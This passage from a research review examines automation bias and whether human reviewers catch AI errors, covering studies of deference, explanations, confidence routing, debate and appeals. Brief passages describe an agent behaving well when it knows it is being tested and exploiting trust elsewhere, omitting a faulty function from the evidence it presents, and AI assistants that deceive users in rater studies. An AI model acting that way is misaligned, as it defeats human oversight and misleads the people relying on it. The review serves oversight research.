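A stricter method is to ask reviewers for an answer before and after they see the machine's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among pathologists, recommends counting how often someone abandons a correct judgement for the machine's wrong one. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a framework by Schemmer and colleagues that also compares first and final decisions. An officer who would have correctly dismissed a flag but confirms it after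 seeing the score has over-relied on the score. An engineer who had no idea whether the code was safe and then accepts the agent's word has not over-relied in this sense, because the engineer had no correct judgement to abandon.

Asking people to commit to a judgment first reduces over-reliance, according to the summary of earlier research in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). An experiment that measures deference this way may therefore find less of it than would occur in an office where the score appears as soon as the officer opens the case.

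Doctors also defer to language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used an advanced model, even when it was wrong. Researchers have suggested that fluent, confident prose makes this bias worse than a bare score does. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls that plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A proper test would give the same reviewers the same cases with the same errors, once with a score and once with a written argument.

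### How to tell the causes apart

Several kinds of evidence would distinguish reviewers who don't look from those who can't tell.

| Test | Result if reviewers aren't looking | Result if they can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Log which evidence they open | They miss errors when they leave the decisive item closed | They open the decisive item and still miss the error |
| Give them the same cases without the machine's answer | They are often right | They do little better than guessing |
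| Allow more time, or pay for right answers | They catch more errors | Little changes |
| Point them to the decisive evidence | They correct the error | They remain unsure or wrong |

By the second test, Skitka's students had enough ability, since those who worked without the monitor missed very few events. The Allegheny screeners could also recognise many wrong scores, but participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had little independent evidence.

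*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applied the first test, again with AI reviewers. The reviewers checked drafts that contained wrong figures and could look up the source of each number. When the researchers told them that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true share was 30%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. When told the true share, they made at least one lookup in every review. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and all 16 errors that got through came from reviews where they never looked at such a line. This is a nearly pure case of inattention. Few studies of human reviewers have comparable logs of what was checked.

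*Bias in the Loop* (2025) tested how the effort of disagreeing affects reviewers by randomly assigning 2,784 people to different versions of a task in which they checked AI suggestions. Those who had to correct any error they flagged were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. An agency that makes officers justify every override in writing, but not every confirmation, may get the same result. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, which also suggests that many of the errors were detectable.

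Incentives should also reduce inattention. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people on adapted versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Faulty AI answers lowered people's accuracy, and using the AI raised their confidence even after errors. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants who were paid for accuracy and told immediately whether each answer was right were far more likely to override wrong advice. But Shaw and Nave found that faulty AI still reduced accuracy under those conditions, so lack of effort explains only part of the effect, even on puzzles that people can solve.

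Extra time is not a fully reliable test of whether reviewers will defer to a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that some studies found people relied on the machine more under time pressure, and others found they relied on it less.

### Difficult questions and a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied people who mostly could not answer the questions alone. In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers told them in the instructions that the model was usually but not always right. For each person, its direct answer was right on three of the four questions. GPT-3.5 is now many generations out of date, so the study is more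 informative about the people than about the model.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. Recchia and colleagues examined all 72 cases in which a participant was right although the model's direct answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model got wrong, so the error-correction rate was 37.5%. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that participants were right on about 82% of the questions the model got right. They corrected 72 of the model's wrong answers but gave wrong answers to roughly 100 questions it had answered correctly, the same pattern as in the worked example.

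Even the 37.5% figure slightly overstates participants' performance. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In four, participants seem to have clicked the opposite of what they meant. In 40, they had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. That took real investigation, but as Recchia and colleagues point out, it would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

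Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy (73% against 69%), but in an exploratory analysis these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. Reading arguments for both answers seems to have made people less willing to simply accept the model's answer.

Telling participants about a £6 bonus had no significant effect. This fits inability, since participants couldn't learn contract law in seven minutes, the median time per question, whatever the bonus. But the incentive was indirect, because participants earned the bonus only if another AI became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating their questioning, and none did. Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and gave them feedback, so the contrast between the two results is suggestive at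 best.

The second study gave people much more opportunity to check the AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered up to 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions on the list were likely to guide a non-expert usefully.

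After their research, participants in both groups grew more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. So did a second wave of participants, who earned $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's argument. The engineer could likewise grow more confident in the new code by confirming that it has a lock, that the lock works and that every function uses it, without checking whether any function reads the balance before taking the lock.

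This is confirmation bias, and it doesn't fit either cause well. The participants often searched for the full 20 minutes, and they would have looked diligent in a log of their activity. The questions weren't entirely beyond them either. Ten other people who did the task without an AI answer averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, but another two scored only 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to support strong conclusions. Still, some of the evidence needed to correct GPT-4 was evidently available online.

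### Knowing the answer already

These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues in 2022, whose participants did better with a model than the participants or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues therefore reanalysed the earlier data. On factual questions, participants whose final answer was right had sent the model fewer messages than those whose answer was wrong, 4.5 on average against 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On questions about a long text, there was no such relationship.

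If people were catching errors by cross-examining the model, longer questioning should have helped, but longer conversations went with more mistakes. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions would also lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

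People can score well by deferring to the model whenever they don't know the answer. Suppose someone knows 30 answers out of 100 and the model is right on 70% of the questions in any group. By deferring on the other 70 questions, they get 30 + 49 = 79 right, compared with 70 for the model alone. But they catch none of the model's 21 errors on those 70 questions, and once the model also knows the 30 answers they know, they contribute nothing. Recchia and colleagues made this point in the version of their paper published in 2026 by AAAI, a major AI conference, while cautioning that their null results are weak evidence about more elaborate methods such as debate.

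### Newer models and 416 raters

Shi and colleagues measured the two rates with more recent models in October 2026. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Tasks included judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which of several statements about a culture were true. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

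Some raters worked alone. Others used "Top-N" assistance, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each but without showing how confident it was. In a third arrangement, Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The error-correction rates and overall figures below come directly from the paper, while the rates for items the model got right follow from the paper's other figures.

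| | Committee right where the model is right | Committee right where the model is wrong | Committee overall | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, raters alone | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Sonnet, with Top-N | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini, raters alone | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini, with smaller questions | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% | 63.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but raters with assistance corrected far fewer of the model's errors. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without assistance to 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. In the deception task, when the candidate Sonnet ranked highest was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, although they couldn't see Sonnet's ranking.

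Shi and colleagues stress that these comparisons are observational. They ran each condition as a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the assistance they received. They also defined the model's errors by its answers when working alone, which sometimes differed from the answers it gave raters.

Two of Shi and colleagues' examples resemble the two causes of deference. In one, a trading agent told its manager about an insider tip, and raters had to say whether its message was deceptive. Three people working alone correctly said no. Three others saw Sonnet's case for "yes" and agreed, but less confidently than the first group had answered. They seem to have had doubts they couldn't resolve. In the other example, an assistant implied that a user was male and then denied having any information about their gender. All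 three unaided raters recognised the deception, taking 22 to 50 seconds. Two of the three with assistance did not, and one person in that group took only nine seconds, which looks more like a failure to read. Shi and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common either kind of deference is.

Of every 100 errors that Sonnet made, unaided committees missed about 63 and assisted ones about 79. If the groups were comparable, assistance accounts for roughly 16 of those 79 misses, or a fifth, and the other 63 would have happened anyway. In Skitka's flight simulator, students missed 3% of the events without the monitor and 41% with it, so by the same calculation the monitor accounted for more than nine-tenths of the misses.

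On this evidence, people defer to capable models in much the same way as they defer to older automation, but that deference causes a smaller share of the errors they miss. Eliminating automation bias would have prevented most of the missed errors in the simulator, but only a small part of those in Shi and colleagues' study. The comparison is crude, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, and because an unaided rater can be inattentive too.

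### When deferring is rational

A reviewer in the worked example could fairly object that deferring looks like good judgement, since someone who is right on 850 cases when working alone would be right on 900 by always accepting the machine's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) supports part of this objection. It separates losses caused by relying on a machine too much or too little from losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad, and compares both with what a rational person would achieve on the same task. By that standard, a reviewer loses nothing by accepting every answer if they have no way to recognise the machine's errors and both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

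People can also defer too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without access. In Recchia's first study, participants who had not read arguments for both sides gave better probability estimates overall, apparently because they trusted a model that was usually right.

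But the best policy for deciding a single case may be useless as oversight. An organisation that already has the machine's answer learns nothing from a reviewer who always repeats it. The reviewer working alone disagrees with the machine on 130 cases (again assuming two possible answers), including 40 that the machine got wrong. If a specialist settled those 130 disagreements correctly, the number of correct decisions would rise from 900 to 940. The reviewer who sees the machine's answer first disagrees on only 33 cases, so the specialist could raise the total to 915. With a reviewer who always accepts the machine's answer, it stays at 900. A reviewer can therefore be less accurate than the machine and still be worth consulting, provided the two make different mistakes and someone can resolve their disagreements.

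Once reviewers defer to a machine, their decisions also stop providing evidence that it is accurate enough to justify deferring. Suppose an update lowers the machine's accuracy from 90% to 70%. A reviewer who accepts everything still agrees with it 100% of the time. A reviewer who judges independently, accepting 90% of its correct decisions and 60% of its wrong ones, would go from agreeing in 87% of cases to 81%, a drop that a manager could notice.

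Relying on an average also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. That may be reasonable for a fixed fraud score applied to ordinary claims. It is much less safe for an agent that could recognise when someone is testing it, because the agent could build a 99% record on work that people check and take advantage of their trust on work they don't. Even a 99% record may not justify approval where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary objection.

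The benefits officer has less reason to defer, because the file contains a payslip that the software never read. Ideally, a reviewer who can't tell whether a decision is right should say so and pass the case on. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice makes people less likely to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate. The engineer's company could make it easier to admit uncertainty by recording engineers' verdicts separately from the verdicts it acts on. It might ship most changes based on the agent's assessment but have engineers judge a random sample before they see the agent's account, with "can't tell" as a permitted answer. If that answer became common, the company would know that its engineers' approvals were no longer evidence that the code was sound.

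## Whether AI assistance improves the reviewer's judgement

Both fields offer help to a reviewer who can't tell whether an output is correct, such as an engineer checking a code change. Fairness and accountability researchers usually propose an explanation of how the system reached its output. Alignment researchers propose a critique of the output, or arguments for and against it. Any of these could help the reviewer find an error, or could only make the machine's answer more persuasive. The reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show which effect the aid had. A useful aid improves the reviewer's judgement when the machine is right and at least doesn't worsen it when the machine is wrong.

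### Explanations that persuade

By 2020, many experiments had found that people make better decisions with an AI that explains its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised, even after they had read its explanations, so removing the people would have worked best. The paper's own experiments used tasks on which the AI and a typical person were about equally accurate. The tasks were judging whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Some of the 1,626 participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer.

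On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time, people alone 82%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. Outperforming both in this way is called complementarity. Accuracy was about the same, at 88%, when an explanation was added. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations there raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by about five points, perhaps because most people could have spotted those mistakes unaided.

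*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think before agreeing with an AI. Its 199 participants looked at photos of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75% of the time. On the questions the AI got wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient 49% of the time, but those who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation found it only 8% of the time. Other participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. They were right on 27% of these questions, so the obstacles recovered a little under half of the loss. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the fall from 49% to 8% reflects the combined effect of the advice and the explanation.

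Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most helped them avoid missing errors. An agency that chose the version its officers preferred could easily end up with the one under which they miss the most errors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the first large review of experiments comparing people assisted by AI with people and AI working alone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

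Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. A plausible reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for scalable oversight, where the AI is by definition better at the task than its overseers.

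### Newer models, mixed results

In October 2026 the same team published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for and read the studies, and the latest run pools 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern has hardly changed. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

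On this measure, explanations went with larger gains over unaided people, but such gains will also grow if people simply follow an AI that is better than they are. Results were better on both measures when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, since studies that use explanations may differ in other ways too.

Experiments are more informative when they report results for the AI's right and wrong answers separately. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not verify a language model's answers. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation it wrote afterwards, made them accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and did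 not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. According to the paper, this does not show that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

The clearest exception is *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT questions. With explanations from a language model, people agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5%, but still missed more than half. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text for mistakes, which Palod's participants couldn't do. Being able to check can't fully explain the improvement, though, because Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions and found that explanations made people do worse when the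 AI was wrong.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined choosing which cases a person should judge with choosing what to show that person. The task was to judge whether a sentence written by Google's chatbot was factually accurate. They used 1,918 sentences from the chatbot's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and took the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as the right answer.

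The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time when judged individually and 80.6% when their answers were combined by majority vote.

In confidence-based routing, the AI decides the cases on which it is confident and people decide the rest. To measure confidence, the researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and counted how many of the others agreed. If 24 out of 40 gave the verdict "accurate", for example, its confidence was 60%. They sent a sentence to people if confidence was 62% or lower, which applied to 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote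 of unaided people 71.3%. The benefit of routing is

gain = share of cases routed × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

or 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points. That took overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people also had the AI's search results and quoted evidence, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

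These are improvements on an AI that was already better than the people helping it. But the AI got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences that people saw. Nobody reviewed the other 125, because the AI was more confident in those answers. If the benefits agency routed fraud flags this way, it would probably make fewer mistakes overall. But a claimant whose back pay the software confidently mistook for wages would get no review unless they appealed.

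### Evidence without a verdict

To find out which kind of help worked, Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The figures below are for individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences. The 45% figure is calculated from the paper's other results.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Overall |
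|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right but far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They had the AI's research but not its conclusion, so they had to reach their own. A quotation can also be sound even when the AI reasons badly from it, which may be why the evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong.

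Routing makes this more important because it selects the cases on which the AI's verdict is least reliable. Here the verdict is wrong in about 40% of those cases, and some displays still show it to the rater.

Raters in another group saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This amounts to a single-round debate with no replies. It didn't cause over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from working alone. The test was weak because the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and because the text was twice as long as the next longest display, so many raters may have ignored it. In a study by Carro and colleagues, people did improve after debates with three short turns on each side.

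Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much, so laziness alone doesn't fully explain the over-reliance.

Practice changed the results more. In a later round, when many raters had done the task before, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, including the AI's confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%, so assistance that helps beginners can hinder experienced raters.

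Much of the two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3% may be due to practice. The unaided votes behind the 89.3% came from the first round, but the evidence-aided votes behind the 91.3% came from a later one that was open to people who had already practised. When the researchers compared only experienced raters, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. The comparison between the ten groups is better evidence that quotations helped, at least for newcomers. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the results, which may make routing look slightly better than it is.

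### Why the result did not carry over

Jain also led a follow-up with different colleagues, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including graduate-level science questions, questions about long stories, factual questions that need a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The answers came from 420 people and GPT-5-mini. The team set aside 300 questions that the model almost always got right, used 40% of the rest to choose thresholds, and tested routing on the remaining 952.

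| | Fact-checking (Jain and colleagues) | Mixed tasks (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI on its least confident items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on those items, majority vote | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from routing to unaided people | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

A gain of 0.4 points is about four items out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the study doesn't establish whether routing helped.

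The gain formula explains much of the difference. In the fact-checking study, people were more accurate than the AI where its confidence was low, because a rater with a search engine can often settle a factual question that a model can't answer reliably. On the mixed tasks, the items that were hard for the model were mostly hard for people too. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router, which always chose the correct answer when either had it, could have added at most about nine points to the model's accuracy.

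The actual router captured very little of that because it depended on the model's confidence. When a correct judgement of one deception transcript was compared with a wrong judgement of another, the model was about equally likely to be more confident in either. None of the 39 ways of calculating confidence that the researchers tried did noticeably better than chance.

People had the most to contribute in cases involving deception. In one set of transcripts, they noticed when an assistant was steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the model was better at detecting suspicious links. A router that recognised the type of threat could have sent each case to whichever was better at judging it. A router that relies only on the model's confidence can't do this, and when the model is confidently wrong about deception, it will keep those cases away from the people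 who might have caught the error.

The original result did hold up on the most similar task, factual questions that needed a web search. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as before. That was only three questions out of 180, but it suggests that routing works where people can look up an answer.

Xu and colleagues also tried two forms of assistance on the items where the model was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from items the model had got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance. This isn't over-reliance by the stricter definition, although the paper calls it that, because the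 assistance gave people little help in catching the model's errors but didn't make them worse at it. In the later and larger study by Shi and colleagues, raters with similar assistance corrected fewer errors than raters without it.

In the second, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and passed the others to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but the final answer was wrong for all 17 deception transcripts in this test.

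In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model divided the transcript into ten questions about things like weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the person never had a chance to consider it. The same could happen to the engineer if an assistant split a review of the account code into questions about what each function does. Every answer might be correct without anyone asking what happens when two functions run at once. Any method that builds a hard judgement from easier ones, including iterated amplification, depends on the easier ones together addressing the original question.

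The study shows that routing may not transfer to other tasks. Neither form of assistance consisted of evidence alone, so the study does not show whether quotations without a verdict would help outside fact-checking.

### What to put in front of a reviewer

Some other work supports showing people the evidence. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations can make people rely more on a language model, while links to sources help them reject its wrong answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, found that explanations built around extracts from the evidence did not cause over-reliance compared with no explanation. So an explanation may be less risky if it points the reader to evidence they can inspect.

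For the engineer, this would mean a display listing every function that changes an account, with the lines where it reads the balance and takes the lock, and no statement that the code is safe. An engineer who knows what a lock is for could see that one function does these steps in the wrong order. Someone who doesn't know would learn nothing from the same lines, and might need an argument explaining why the order matters. Showing evidence works well against over-reliance on the AI, but does little for reviewers who lack the knowledge to interpret it.

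The value of quoted evidence also depends on who selects it. *Show me the evidence* warns that cherry-picked extracts could be highly persuasive, especially when the documents are long. In the DeepMind study, software checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. This prevents invented quotations, but relevant evidence can still be left out. For example, an agent submitting code for approval could list nine correct functions and omit a faulty tenth. A debate should expose such an omission, but opposing arguments have so far had less consistent effects on reviewers. In the experiments by Bansal and by Jain, presenting both sides didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Recchia and colleagues found much the same, although their participants seemed to do better on cases the model got wrong.

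A reviewer who spots an error may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, so they could partly tell the two apart. But they changed their own ratings only slightly more often after a planted error (21%) than after a correct output (17%). An experiment that asks people whether they agree with the AI may therefore overstate how many errors they would correct.

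### Explaining a decision to two readers

Contestability rules generally require an organisation to explain a decision to the person it affects, and an official reviewing the case may well find the same explanation in the file. It could help the person contest the decision but make the official more inclined to uphold it. Suppose the benefits agency's notice states that the claimant received €2,300 from a former employer on 14 March and didn't declare it. The claimant recognises the payment as back pay and knows which payslip to send. The officer reads a specific and factually correct reason for the flag, and may find it convincing.

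This is an inference, since none of these studies gave the same explanation to both decision subjects and the officials reviewing their cases. It rests on the finding that explanations often make people more likely to accept wrong answers they can't easily check, and on a claimant's ability to check a claim about their own wages better than almost anyone. The claimant also has a strong reason to look for a mistake.

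There is also some evidence that AI assistance helps reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI recommendations in the review of rulings that courts make when a defendant doesn't respond. Reviewers followed some wrong recommendations in cases they would have judged correctly alone, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses. An officer with a complete file might do as well. The risk of accepting wrong advice is probably greatest when the file contains little besides the software's account of the case.

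An agency could use old flags whose correct outcomes it now knows to test whether the software's explanations improve officers' judgement. It would give officers the records for each case, add the explanation to a random half, and compare how often they upheld incorrect flags with and without it. It would also show claimants either the explanation or a bare notice and ask whether they would dispute the decision. If explanations increased both justified disputes and wrongly upheld flags, the agency would know that it shouldn't give claimants and officers the same text.

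Without telling claimants any less, the officer could read the records and the claimant's evidence and write down a provisional decision before seeing the software's reasons. The results from Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this would reduce deference without eliminating it. Officers may dislike waiting for the reasons. When Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people who had just overseen an AI grading system what they needed, insight into how the AI made its decisions was one of their main requests, though the study didn't test whether it would help them catch errors. Officers do need to see the reasons eventually. If an officer corrects this claimant's case without learning that the software counts back pay as income, they can't report the fault, and it will cause errors in later cases.

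## Whether affected people catch errors that reviewers miss

People affected by a decision might catch errors that officials miss. An officer who reads the file before seeing the software's reasons still can't find a payslip that nobody has sent in. The claimant has the payslip, knows what the payment was for, and loses money if the agency gets it wrong. A second official reviewing the same file has none of these advantages and may add little. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, a random 5–10% of draft opinions went through quality review. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) report in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that Ames and colleagues found in 2019 that this review had no appreciable effect on how often a case was later sent back.

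### Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. For many costly treatments, the insurer has to approve a request before it will pay. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests in 2024, according to the health policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, but insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

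About 115 of every 1,000 denials were appealed and at least 93 were overturned, or roughly 380,000 in a year. AHA's *KFF* (2025) summarises 2023 figures that work out at 117 appeals and 96 reversals per 1,000 denials.

Nobody knows how many of the other 885 denials were wrong. The overall error rate would be 9.3% if all of them were right, 27% if one in five was wrong, and about 81% if they were wrong as often as the appealed denials. The people who appeal aren't a random sample, so the error rate among the other denials can't be inferred from their success rate. Doctors may encourage patients with strong cases to appeal, and some patients with equally strong cases are too ill to try.

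KFF's figures don't cover automation, so it is also unclear how much software contributed to these denials. Families of two dead patients are suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool they say the insurer used to override physicians and end nursing care too early. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, denies using it to make coverage decisions.

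AI has a more clearly documented role in WISeR, a pilot that began in January 2026 in six states and covers traditional Medicare. The government invited private contractors to use AI in reviewing requests and pays them a share of the money Medicare saves. A clinician must review every denial, and the contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). That penalty depends on people appealing, and in traditional Medicare in 2022, 6.4% of denials led to an appeal and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, a contractor would keep its payment on about 98% of its denials.

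### What a reversal proves

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, set out what an organisation can infer from its own reversals. Let D be the number of decisions against people, R the number reversed on appeal, and ε the share of reversals that did not correct a genuine mistake. Then

share of decisions that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε)R / D

This holds no matter how unrepresentative the appellants are. If fewer people appeal, R is smaller and the minimum is less informative, but it is still a minimum. In the paper's example, a platform promises an error rate of at most 3%, removes a million posts, and reverses 47,000 of the removals. It has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified.

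In the Medicare figures, ε could be large. KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked a required document. If that explains half the reversals, the minimum falls from 9.3% to about 4.6%.

Agarwal and colleagues don't count a reversal as a correction if it rests on new evidence. That rule is reasonable for judging reviewers, who can't be blamed for ignoring a document they never had, but it leaves out the errors that only the affected person could have caught. If the claimant's payslip was not in the file, the officer could have reviewed the flag competently and the agency would still have taken money from someone entitled to it. An agency that wants to know what appeals contribute should record whether each successful appeal brought new facts or pointed out something the reviewer had missed.

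Appeals also tend to reveal only the errors that harm the person affected. A claimant whose payments stop by mistake has a reason to complain, but one whose fraud went unnoticed does not.

### Content moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act partly corrects that imbalance. Users can challenge a platform's decision to remove their post or suspend their account, and people who reported a post can challenge a decision to leave it up. By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

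Maynard calculated in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, based on the platforms' own reports. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, receive weaker complaints or be less willing to admit errors. It also suspended about 1.5 million users for repeatedly filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which could deter honest appeals as well as spam.

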